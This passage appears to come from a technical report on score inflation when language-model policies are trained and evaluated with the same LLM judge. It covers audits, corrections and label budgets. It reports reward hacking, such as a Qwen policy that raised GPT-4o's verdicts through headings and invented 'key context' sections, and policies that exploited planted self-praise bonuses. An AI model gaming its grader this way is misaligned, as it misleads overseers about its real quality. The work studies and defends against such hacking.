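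The choice of held-out items matters more than their number. A random fifth of an existing rubric would omit whatever the full rubric omits. In the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, about 90 percent of the weight rewarded answers for including something. A random sample would have nearly the same weighting, so longer answers would probably score better on it too. The advisers should instead write items about what the rubric neglects, such as false claims and irrelevant advice.

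A reworded judge prompt is the equivalent of a style audit item. The team could describe the same requirement differently, reorder the items, or ask whether an answer fails a requirement instead of whether it meets it. If the gain shrinks under the new wording, part of it depended on the old wording, but if it doesn't shrink, the judge may have the same bias under both. Rewording requires only extra grading, while held-out items also require experts to write them and deprive training of guidance that might have improved the policy.

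### Three reward models from one dataset

When developers train a reward model on human preferences, they can also train two others as controls, one on the same data with a different random seed and one on separate data. They then optimize the policy against the original reward model only and score the policy's outputs with all three.

Suppose the reward model's error has three independent parts: s, which depends on the random seed; d, which depends on the particular examples in the training data; and c, which is common to all three models. If the parts have the same variances in every model, the earlier formulas for best-of-n selection give

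gain in reward − gain on the same-data control = k·var(s)/sd(R)

gain on the same-data control − gain on the separate-data control = k·var(d)/sd(R)

The first gap comes from quirks of one trained model, and the second from quirks of its data. For example, let quality have a variance of 1, s a variance of 0.2, and d and c variances of 0.4 each. Choosing the best of 100 answers then gives these average gains:

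| Measure | Errors it shares with the reward model | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | All | 3.55 |
| Control with the same data | Data and common errors | 3.19 |
| Control with separate data | Common errors | 2.48 |
| Target quality | None | 1.77 |

The two controls detect 1.07 of the 1.78 points of inflation. The rest comes from c and goes undetected, for the same reason that a second judge misses the errors it shares with the first. In language models, c is likely to be large if all three reward models start from the same pretrained model and learn from people with the same tastes. If those people preferred long answers, reward models trained on either dataset will learn that preference.

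The method comes from drug research. Renz and colleagues (*On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*, 2019) used machine-learning models to predict whether molecules would act on a chosen protein, and search algorithms to design molecules that scored highly. They split the known molecules in two, trained one model on the first half to guide the search, and trained the two kinds of control. The guiding model's scores rose more than the controls' scores. Many of the new molecules looked promising partly because of the guiding model's peculiarities.

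In *Explaining and Avoiding Failure Modes in Goal-Directed Generation of Small Molecules*, Langevin and colleagues (2022) disputed the cause, attributing the problem to the predictive models and their data rather than the search algorithms. They found that even before any search, the existing molecules that one model rated highest tended to receive lower scores from the others. With more suitable models and data, the search found molecules that also scored well with the control models.

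This is also the winner's curse, but among existing molecules. The reported gain is inflated under either explanation, but the remedy differs. If the scorers cause the problem, better data might help, but replacing the search algorithm won't help much. A team can check for the same pattern by sampling many answers from the untrained policy, selecting those with the highest rewards, and scoring them with the controls. If the gap between the rewards and the control scores is larger after training, the policy has probably moved toward answers on which the models disagree more.

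The method requires three trained reward models, and the one used for optimization gets less data. The effect may be small, since by the formula from Aouad and colleagues, going from 100,000 comparisons to 50,000 lowers the attainable gain by at most about 3 percent. The method doesn't work for an off-the-shelf judge that the team only prompts, because the team can't retrain it on separate data.

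### Changing the format but not the content

A team can also rewrite answers without changing what they assert and then grade them again. If the rewrite preserves quality, any change in score beyond the judge's usual variation is an error. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accidental case that shows the value and limits of this test.

Su trained language models with several mixtures of rewards. In one of 16 runs, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, while GPT-4o compared its responses with the correct answers. Around step 400, the model's score began to climb steeply, including on SimpleQA, a different set of factual questions not used in training. On the training curves, its SimpleQA score rose from about 5 percent to about 95 percent.

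A later check used a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions. The judge marked 31.3 percent of the responses correct, and its score had risen much less than the curves had shown. But only 6.7 percent of the responses contained the correct answer or its main words. Chance variation in the judge did not explain the difference, because five repeated gradings gave scores between 32 and 34 percent. The policy had started to write longer responses with headings, bold text, bullet points and invented sections of "key context".

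Su then had GPT-4o, and later GPT-5, add similar formatting to responses from several models without changing their answers. The table compares the exploited run with the base model:

| SimpleQA responses | Base model | Exploited run | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written, GPT-4o's verdict | 5.3% | 31.3% | 26.0 |
| Reformatted by GPT-4o, same judge | 17.3% | 41.3% | 24.0 |
| Reformatted by GPT-5, same judge | 20.0% | 30.0% | 10.0 |
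| Contain the correct answer or its main words | 8.0% | 6.7% | −1.3 |

The base model's score rose by 12 to 15 points after reformatting, which is strong evidence that the judge rewarded structure. Su argues that the exploited run's score barely changed because its format already suited the judge. That fits the result when GPT-5 did the reformatting, but the same run gained 10 points when GPT-4o did it. On HotpotQA, the exploited run lost about 4 or 5 points with either reformatter.

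Reformatting both models' responses makes their style more alike, so the remaining difference should depend less on format. The GPT-5 version reveals 16 points of inflation, compared with only 2 for the GPT-4o version. The last row suggests that the policy hadn't improved at all, but a team that relied on GPT-4o's rewrites would have concluded that almost the whole gain was real.

The comparison is imprecise because, with 150 questions, a score near 30 percent has a standard error of almost 4 points. A reformatter that knows the correct answer might add it by accident, which would raise the score legitimately. Checking the rewritten responses for the correct answer would help rule that out. The word-matching check is crude because it can miss a correct paraphrase or accept a response that mentions the right answer and then rejects it.

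Su later replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line prompt that asks only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and has seen no reward hacking since. But the same new judge is used for both training and evaluation, so its score alone could not reveal a flaw that a policy had learned to exploit. Someone would have to keep comparing its judgments with a separate check like the one that exposed the first case.

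Rewriting an answer takes only one extra model call and one extra grading. The method works best when the team already suspects a particular bias. It can't reveal errors that survive the rewrite, such as false claims that the judge scores as correct. A lower score after the rewrite doesn't always indicate bias, because clear formatting sometimes makes an answer more useful. The team therefore has to decide beforehand whether formatting is part of the quality it wants to measure.

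### A signal from the policy itself

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no second judge. It uses the probabilities that the policy assigns to its own answers. At each checkpoint, they show the policy a question together with its rubric and have it write ten answers. They then calculate how probable each answer is with the rubric in view and how probable it would be if the policy saw only the question, as it does in training. The *self-internalization gap* is the average, over all answers, of

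log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric

Suppose an answer has an average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) of −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, so the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means that the policy is almost as likely to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. The size of the gap estimates the average per-token KL divergence between the policy's answer distributions with and without the rubric.

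Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the gap on 300 test questions for the medical and science runs described earlier. Within each of the four runs, it correlated with the score from the panel of three outside models at between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise and then flatten will correlate highly even if they are largely unrelated, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 training steps of the panel score's peak. The training judge's score always peaked at or next to the last checkpoint, so in the runs with the weak judge it did not show that the policy had stopped improving.

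One possible explanation is that the rubric-guided answers reflect how the policy interprets the rubric. The policy's ordinary answers would then become more like the rubric-guided ones while it learns to meet the requirements, and stop doing so once it starts to gain credit from the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the rubric-guided answers did not get worse during training and that answer length didn't explain the pattern. They saw the same pattern with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

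A team can use the signal to decide when to stop training, but not to measure how much of the judge's reported gain up to that point was real. The signal also can't detect faults in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers.

With this calculation, three leading models don't have to grade every checkpoint. The policy still has to write 3,000 answers each time, and the team needs access to the policy's probabilities. Each configuration had only one training run, so it is unclear how closely the two peaks would match in repeated runs.

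### Planting a known flaw

These methods are of little use unless they detect real inflation. Testing them requires a training run in which researchers know what went wrong and when. Wang and colleagues created such runs in CHERRL, a testbed in which they added known biases to a judge.

For the six runs in which the policy learned to collect the bonus, they date the start of the exploitation to when two measures have each passed a threshold. The measures are the average difference between scores with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the planted feature. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and took the most common starting step as the reference. They also report the range from the earliest to the latest starting step.

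The detector is a language-model agent that reads the training log. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not to the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses what shortcut the policy might be using, measures how often the shortcut appears, and narrows down when it became common. In the table, total error is the sum of the distances between the detected and reference starting steps:

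| Detector | Runs detected | Total error in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized agent, best version | 6 of 6 | 120 |
| Specialized agent, other version | 6 of 6 | 167 |
| General coding agent, best version | 6 of 6 | 198 |
| General coding agent, worst version | 6 of 6 | 420 |
| Monitor that examines each step separately | 3 of 6 | 217 on the runs it detected |

The best detector was off by an average of 20 steps. Its largest error was 82 steps, in a run where the starting point was unclear, and even that estimate was within the reference range. Giving the step-by-step monitor the scores as well did not help; it still missed three runs, probably because a stylistic habit is hard to notice without comparing answers from different stages of training.

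The comparison covers only runs in which exploitation occurred, so it doesn't show how often the detector raises false alarms. The planted biases, such as self-praise and blessing phrases, are also easier to name than many real ones. The weak medical judge gave credit for vague, nearly sufficient answers, and a detector that finds self-praise might miss those. Each run had only one added bias, while real judges have many.

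The testbed also shows that an ordinary benchmark can miss the problem. After training on instruction following with the self-praise bonus, the policy scored 23.7 on IFBench, an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 after training without a planted bias. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge favored some of the habits the policies had learned.

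A team could test its own audit by adding a small reward bonus for a chosen feature, retraining the policy, and checking whether the audit detects the damage. This requires at least one more training run. If the audit misses the damage, a clean result from it means little. If it detects the damage, the team has evidence only that the audit works for similar biases.

### Negative controls and sensitivity bounds

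A *negative control* is a comparison in which there should be no real effect. If an effect appears anyway, it must come from error. The random reward in Agnihotri and Kapoor's mathematics experiment was a negative control.

The finance team could also test the judge by having it grade each answer against a rubric written for an unrelated question. An answer about pensions should not earn credit for explaining the fees on early mortgage repayment, before or after training. If the average score on these unrelated rubrics rises by 8 points after training, the policy has learned to write in a way that earns credit regardless of the subject.

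The team might subtract 8 points from its measured gain, but that assumes the judge gives as much undeserved credit with the right rubric as with the wrong one. It probably gives more with the right rubric, because an answer on the right topic contains more that the judge can mistake for a met requirement. Even if the control score doesn't rise, the judge may still give undeserved credit to relevant but inadequate answers. The control requires grading each answer one extra time, and someone has to remove general items that any good answer could meet, such as a clear opening.

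A rewrite-based audit also reveals only part of the inflation, as *CleanScore* (2026) points out. Instead of treating the measured part as the total, a team can calculate how large the hidden part would have to be to change its conclusion. This is a *sensitivity bound*. Let ΔS be the measured gain, m the inflation that the audit found, and g the largest plausible ratio of hidden inflation to m. The real gain is then at least

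ΔS − (1 + g)·m

The finance team measured a gain of 1.8 points. If rewriting the answers exposes 0.5 points of inflation, the bound stays above zero as long as g is less than 2.6. The team can therefore claim that the policy improved only if the hidden inflation is less than 2.6 times as large as the part it found. The calculation is simple, but g can't be estimated from the data.

Su's case shows how hard it is to choose g. If the word-matching check is correct, the inflation was 27.3 points. GPT-5's rewrites exposed 16.0 of those points, so the hidden part was 0.7 times as large as the measured part. GPT-4o's rewrites exposed only 2.0 points, so the hidden part was almost 13 times as large as the measured part. With g set to 1, the lower bound on the real gain would have been −6 points using GPT-5's rewrites, which is consistent with the word-matching result of −1.3. Using GPT-4o's rewrites,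 the lower bound would have been 22 points, well above that result.

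## Can an inflated score be corrected?

A team can correct an inflated gain by estimating how much the scorer's average error changed during training. The measured gain (ΔS) is the real gain (ΔQ) plus the change in error (ΔE), so subtracting an estimate of ΔE from ΔS gives an estimate of the real gain. The estimate of ΔE can come from other metrics, human labels or, without labels, an assumption about how much error two judges share.

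### Correction from other metrics

MINTADJUST, a correction for translation metrics, assumes that other metrics are less distorted than the optimized one. It also assumes that the usual relationship between the metrics would have held if nobody had optimized any of them. Pombal and colleagues tried it on the WMT24 entrant that had used COMET to select its translations. The method needs no human judgments and works as follows:

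1. Collect translations that no metric helped to select. The researchers used the ordinary output of the same model, Tower-v2.
2. Score each translation with COMET and with four other metrics (chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX).
3. Train a regression model to predict the COMET score from the other four scores.
4. Score the competing systems' translations with the four other metrics, and use the regression model's prediction in place of the real COMET score.

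Suppose COMET gives a selected translation 90, but the translation's scores on other metrics are typical of translations that COMET rates at 86. The corrected score is then 86.

The researchers compared the results with human ratings, using only pairs of systems that included the affected one. The strong systems were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Agreement with human raters | COMET, uncorrected | MINTADJUST |
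|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems, all pairs | 0.8277 | 0.8278 |
| Ranking systems, strong systems only | 0.6775 | 0.6846 |
| Ranking single translations, all pairs | 0.4955 | 0.4956 |
| Ranking single translations, strong systems only | 0.4458 | 0.4551 |

The correction made practically no difference over all pairs and helped slightly among strong systems. Of the 18 combinations of input metrics and training systems tested, the best reached 0.8656 over all pairs. That figure is probably too optimistic, because choosing the best of 18 results after seeing them is another case of the winner's curse. Using only chrF and BLEU as inputs gave the worst results, between 0.60 and 0.65. These two metrics probably share the fewest errors with COMET, but they predict it poorly.

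Shared error limits any correction of this kind. In the earlier two-scorer model, suppose the team has many other metrics whose errors all correlate at 0.6 with the reward model's and with one another's. Combining these metrics doesn't remove the error they share, so the correction removes only the inflation caused by errors unique to the reward model, and 60 percent of the total inflation remains. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that the input metrics are biased too, and hope that using many of them dilutes the bias.

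A correction can also remove part of the real gain. If the regression model uses only one other metric, and that metric's errors are as large as the reward model's but unrelated to them, its predictions are pulled toward the average. In the earlier best-of-100 example, the corrected score would rise by only 0.89, half the real gain. This underestimate matters less for ranking systems, the task MINTADJUST was tested on, than for measuring how much a system improved.

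Some teams correct for a specific bias instead, for example by subtracting the points that a judge typically gives for length. This assumes that length has nothing to do with quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports results on a set of news summaries where human quality scores rose with length (a correlation of 0.79). After correcting for length, the share of the best summaries that the method found fell from 0.52 to 0.43. The correction helped only where the reference labels did not reflect the judge's preference. A team needs human labels to find out whether the correction would help, and it can use those labels to correct the score directly.

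### Correction from human labels

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs under evaluation, and that the labels measure the target quality. It assumes nothing about how good the judge is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, as a way for scientists to use cheap machine predictions alongside a few expensive measurements. For an average score, the formula is

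corrected score = judge's average on the unlabelled outputs + average of (human label − judge's score) on the labelled outputs

The second term estimates the judge's error and removes it. If n is the number of labelled outputs and N the number of unlabelled ones, the 95 percent interval is

± 1.96 · √(s²/n + t²/N)

where s is the standard deviation of the human-minus-judge differences and t is the standard deviation of the judge's scores. A bad judge makes s larger and the interval wider, but it doesn't bias the result.

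Suppose the household-finance team switches to pass-or-fail grading. The judge passes 52 percent of the old policy's answers and 74 percent of the new policy's. Financial advisers then grade 400 answers from each policy.

| | Old policy | New policy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 52% | 74% | 22 |
| Average human-minus-judge difference | 0 | −12 | −12 |
| Corrected pass rate | 52% | 62% | 10 |

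The corrected gain is 10 points, so more than half of the measured gain was inflation. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.45 for each policy and the unlabelled samples are very large, the standard error of each corrected rate is 0.45/√400, or 2.25 points. The standard error of the gain is √2 times that, or about 3.2 points. This gives an interval of about ±6 points, so the real gain is probably between 4 and 16 points.

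Suppose the advisers had graded only the old policy's answers. The average difference there is 0, so the team would leave both scores unchanged and report a gain of 22. They would report the same gain if the judge had overrated the old policy by 5 points, because subtracting the same amount from both scores doesn't change the gain. The false result would also look very precise, because with 10,000 judged answers per policy, the interval around it would be only ±1.3 points.

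Because optimization changes the judge's errors, the team needs new labels for each policy whose score it wants to report. Labels that trained the reward model are also unsuitable because, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns, a scorer's errors look too small on the data it learned from, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow. If a team must use one set of labels both to train a scorer and to correct it, it can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023), which gives more precise results than setting aside part of the labels for training. This method addresses only reuse, so the labels must still come from the policy under evaluation.

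The interval covers chance variation in which answers the advisers graded, but not faults in their grading. If the advisers also overrate long answers, the corrected gain is still inflated.

### Correction from the judge's error rates

A different formula uses the judge's error rates on good and bad answers. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for pass-or-fail judging. Let q₁ be the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of bad answers that it rejects. The method assumes that both rates are the same on the labelled answers as on the answers under evaluation. If θ is the true share of good answers, the judge's pass rate p is

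p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)·(1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on win rates from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the bias for all six models, and the 95 percent intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99 percent of the time. They also show that it stays accurate when the labelled and evaluated sets have different shares of good answers, a difference that would bias prediction-powered inference. Evaluators may therefore want to label one set of answers and reuse the error rates for every later model.

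Reusing the rates after training can make inflation worse. If q₁ and q₀ stay fixed, subtracting the first equation for the old policy from the one for the new policy gives

change in p = J · (change in θ)

Because J is at most 1, a judge with fixed error rates never overstates an improvement in the true pass rate. Inflation therefore means that the error rates have changed, which violates the method's assumption that they stay fixed.

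In the finance example, the numbers imply that the judge accepted 81 percent of the old policy's good answers and rejected 79 percent of its bad ones, for a J of 0.59. It accepted 92 percent of the new policy's good answers but rejected only 56 percent of its bad ones. The formula gives the correct 62 percent when it uses the new rates, but with the old rates it divides the apparent 22-point gain by 0.59 and gives 37 points, almost four times the real gain.

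Fiedler (2026) found errors of this kind with real judges in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology and mathematics questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge:

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 | 0.3 |
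| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Corrected with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Corrected with labels from each model | 14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The shared correction reversed the order of the models, with an interval from −49 to −19 that excluded zero. Correcting with labels from each model restored the right order but overstated the lead, and the interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, narrowly missed the true value. Fiedler concludes that no correction is dependable when the judge is this poor. In mathematics, the difference between the two values of J could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind when the models were practically equal. He recommends measuring J separately for each model and making a weaker claim if J is low or differs between them.

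Neither model in this comparison was trained against the judge. A judge's error rates are more likely to change when it scores a policy that was trained against it.

### How many labels a judge can save

If the finance team needs 800 expert grades anyway, it could ignore the judge and simply compare the experts' pass rates. In the example, that would give the same expected gain of 10 points with only a slightly wider interval:

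| Method, with 400 labels per policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±6.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, judge weighted optimally | ±5.6 |

The last row uses a refinement from *PPI++* (2023), which gives the judge less weight when its scores are less informative. The team subtracts the judge's average score on the labelled outputs from its average on all the outputs, multiplies the difference by λ, and adds the result to the average human label. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. Here the best λ is about 0.6. Choosing λ this way keeps a poor judge from making the estimate less precise than one based on the labels alone.

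The benefit is small because the judge's verdicts don't predict the experts' grades well enough. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove how large it can be for pass-or-fail scores. Let r be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores. However many outputs the judge grades, no unbiased method that treats the scores as a black box can make n randomly chosen labels worth more than

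n/(1 − r²)

The paper then proves that r² is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. This is usually the case when the newest models are better than any available judge. A judge can then at most halve the number of labels needed, so a team that would have needed 1,000 still needs at least 500.

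The finance judge agrees with the advisers on 78 percent of the new policy's answers, and only 62 percent of the policy's answers are good, so the second result doesn't apply. But r² is only 0.28, so adding the judge's scores to the 400 labels gives at most the precision of about 560 labels. For the old policy, r² is 0.35 and the limit is about 620.

A judge that agrees closely with experts doesn't necessarily reduce the number of expert labels needed. If 95 percent of answers are good and a judge accepts a random 95 percent of all answers, it agrees with the experts about 90 percent of the time, although its verdicts contain no information about which answers are good. Heavy optimization can have a similar effect. Once a policy has learned to write answers that the judge nearly always accepts, the verdicts hardly vary and can't help distinguish good answers from bad ones, so the judge reduces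 the need for labels least when the policy has exploited it most.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving in labels on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for expert evaluators. When the judge gave pass-or-fail verdicts, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead raised the saving somewhat. The possible saving is also larger when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, one label combined with the judge's verdicts can be worth up to four labels alone.

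Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison for their own correction, which can do worse than using no judge. By their formula, when half the answers are good and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, the judge must be right at least 85 percent of the time for the correction to beat using the same number of labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. Even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier to judge.

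A team should therefore decide how many labels to collect almost as if it had no judge. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for this, and warns that researchers who treat predictions as real labels collect too few real ones. In the finance example, a team needs about 320 labels per policy for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 10-point gain, and about 1,270 for a real 5-point gain. If both policies answer the same questions, the team can compare them question by question, which usually reduces the number of labels needed.

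### A range when there are no labels

Without labels, a team can still calculate what the real gain would be under different assumptions about shared error. Let G be the gain on the training judge and H the gain on a second judge. Assume that a share ρ of the training judge's inflation also appears in the second judge's scores. The gap between the gains, G − H, is then 1 − ρ times the inflation, so

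real gain = G − (G − H)/(1 − ρ)

In the two-scorer selection model, ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors if those errors are equally large. The formula also holds for reinforcement learning if ρ is instead defined as the share of inflation that carries over.

Suppose the finance team's original grades, which rose by 1.8 points on the training judge, rose by 1.3 points on a second judge.

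| Assumed ρ | Inflation in the training judge's gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 1.67 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 2.50 | −0.70 |

The real gain reaches zero at ρ = 0.72. This restates the earlier sensitivity bound, with g, the ratio of hidden to measured inflation, equal to ρ/(1 − ρ).

The studies described earlier found average error correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6 between capable judges, so the team might use a range from 0.3 to 0.7 and report a real gain of between 0.1 and 1.1 points. The data don't justify a narrower range, because those correlations may not hold for a trained policy. The judges' errors may also differ in size. If the second judge's errors are 1.5 times as large as the training judge's, a correlation of 0.6 means that 90 percent of the inflation carries over to its score, and the estimated real gain becomes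 −3.2 points.

The team should choose the range before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to stop just short of the value at which the gain disappears. Opoku and Banahene (2026) do this in *CleanScore*, their audit for leaked test questions. They compare a model's accuracy on published questions with its accuracy on reworded versions, and use questions that were never public to estimate how much rewording alone changes the score. That estimate may not apply exactly to the published questions, so they report results for several sizes of mismatch that they chose in advance.

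They also measured how much such an audit misses by deliberately training four models on leaked questions. This raised accuracy by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. An audit that compares the two detects only the 6-point difference, so they estimated that it missed 76 percent of the effect, with an interval from 50 to 113 percent. A team with a second judge could measure ρ in a similar way, by paying for human labels on one training run and comparing both judges' gains with the real gain. This estimate would be a better starting point than a correlation from someone else's data, although ρ could differ in the next run.

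### Giving every model the same preparation

Researchers can try to equalize the models' preparation before the test instead of correcting their scores. They give every model additional training of the same kind, assuming that enough of it removes any head start. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) applied this idea to 56 models that had not been tuned to follow instructions in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU than older ones trained with the same amount of computation, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

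The researchers suspected that the newer models had been trained more on similar questions, which is different from training on the test itself. They fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage then became small and statistically insignificant. As a check, they fine-tuned only some of the older models this way, which produced a gap much like the original one. When they trained all of them, the gap disappeared again.

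Wang and Heckel (2026) used reinforcement learning for the same purpose in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. Each model first practiced on a single question with a known answer, then on the test questions without their answers, where it was rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for reasoning had a reported average lead of 27 points over the base model, but the lead almost vanished once all the models had practiced this way. Some models kept an advantage, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions.

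To compare its policy with a rival model that has never trained on the team's rubric, the finance team could train both models against the same judge for the same number of steps. If the rival caught up, the policy's earlier lead came from training that any model could receive. The team would need access to the rival's weights, and the comparison would rank the models as they are after this training rather than as they are now.

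MMLU and GSM8K have answer keys, so the scores in these studies were accurate and only the models' preparation was unequal. Training both models against a judge, however, would leave the judge's errors in place and inflate both scores. The inflation cancels out of the comparison only if both models exploit the judge equally, and in the experiments with planted biases, the policies started exploiting it at very different times.

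Equal preparation cannot help measure how much one policy gained from training. Giving the old policy the same training would turn it into the new policy, so the measured difference would disappear whether or not the gain was real.

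## When may one scorer serve for both, and what should a report disclose?

Developers can safely train and evaluate with the same scorer when its verdict establishes whether an output has the target quality. A proof checker, for example, verifies that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. If the target quality is a valid proof of a given formal statement, any proof that passes has that quality, barring a bug in the checker. Training then has no scoring error to exploit, and a second checker would add almost nothing. However, the checker doesn't test whether the formal statement matches the conjecture it was translated from. If someone mistranslated the conjecture, the policy may have proved something easier.

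Bansal and colleagues list proofs and software tests together as tasks with automatic rewards, but tests are a weaker case because they cover only some of a program's possible inputs. A program that fails on 1 percent of inputs passes 50 random tests about 60 percent of the time. A policy trained on a fixed set of tests can also learn to treat the tested inputs as special cases, so that more programs pass without more of them being correct. Fresh tests would reveal this, but they would still miss failures on kinds of input the test writers never considered, such as an empty file.

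One scorer is also enough when the question is only which algorithm raises a given reward the most. Suppose one training algorithm raises the household-finance judge's average grade by 1.8 points and another raises it by 1.2. The judge's grade is the right measure for this comparison if the team uses new questions and repeats the runs. But the team can't conclude that the first algorithm produces better financial advice, since it may only have exploited the judge's preference for long answers faster.

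### Three arrangements in current use

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, used the same judge, GPT-OSS-20B, for training and evaluation. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote about 100,000 questions and rubrics from scientific and technical documents. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer the questions without access to the documents, while the judge had both the source passage and the rubric. On questions kept out of training, the Llama model's average score from the judge rose from 26.1 to 71.7 percent.

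Because the test questions are new, the policy can't have scored well by memorizing training questions, but it may have learned a way of answering that this judge overrates. The researchers acknowledge this and say the judge's reliability isn't settled, because they haven't compared the judge with human graders or a second judge. They also used the held-out score to choose which checkpoint to report. In another comparison, the same judge rated the trained policy almost as highly as GPT-OSS-120B, but only the policy had been trained against that judge.

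Accuracy also rose by an average of 5.1 points on four reasoning benchmarks with answer keys, so the policy probably improved at something other than raising the judge's scores. But these benchmarks measure a different quality and can't show how much of the 45.6-point rise was real. Most of the accuracy gain came from two versions of GPQA, a multiple-choice science test on which the untrained model had scored about as well as guessing.

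Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, tested a new way to combine rubric items that depend on one another. For example, an answer should earn less credit for using evidence well if the evidence is wrong. They trained with Qwen3-8B as the judge and evaluated with the larger Qwen3-32B. Using a different judge for evaluation removes score inflation caused by mistakes peculiar to the smaller judge, but not inflation caused by mistakes common to the Qwen3 family or by faults in the rubrics, which both judges used.

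Lv and colleagues then had outside graders score the same policies. The table shows how far their method led the usual weighted sum, averaged over two policies:

| Benchmark | Lead according to Qwen3-32B | Lead according to the outside grader | Outside grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 7.3 points | 6.3 points | GPT-4.1 |
| WritingBench | 5.9 points | 5.4 points | The benchmark's own critic model |
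| PLawBench (legal cases) | 7.1 points | 6.3 points | Gemini |

With the outside graders, each lead was 86 to 92 percent of its original size. Family bias could explain the difference, but so could differences in how the graders use the scale. The table compares two trained policies, so any inflation common to both cancels out, and the figures don't show how much either policy improved through training. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred the new method's answer in 72.9 percent of the cases without a tie. They judged how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether the facts were right.

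*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) used its strongest grader, GPT-OSS-120B, only to evaluate the trained policies. The training judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which comes from a different developer than the evaluator, or GPT-OSS-20B, which comes from the same model family, so errors common to that family could still inflate the result. Two of the four test sets also had rubrics from a different source than the training rubrics, so a flaw found only in the training rubrics could not inflate scores on those two sets. No human graded the policies' answers, so errors common to most language models would go unnoticed in every run.

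### What a second judge costs

Cost is a good reason to train with a cheap judge but rarely a good reason to skip a separate final evaluation, because training requires far more verdicts than evaluation does. Bhattarai and colleagues' judge scored 2,048 answers per training step, which took up most of the running time. Lv and colleagues' policies produced 896 answers per step for 350 steps, or about 314,000 answers, while their three validation sets contain 650 questions. Suppose an evaluation judge costs 20 times as much per answer as the training judge, as the audit judge in *Rubric Dropout* did. Grading 650 answers with it would add about 4 percent to the cost of judging, whereas training with it would multiply that cost by 20.

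A separate judge can still make the estimate worse if it is much noisier. Suppose the training judge overstates a gain by 0.2 points and has a standard error of 0.1. Its typical error is √(0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.22 points. An independent judge with no inflation but a standard error of 0.4 would usually be further from the truth. Grading four times as many answers would halve the independent judge's standard error to 0.2, making it slightly more accurate than the training judge, whose inflation would not shrink with more answers.

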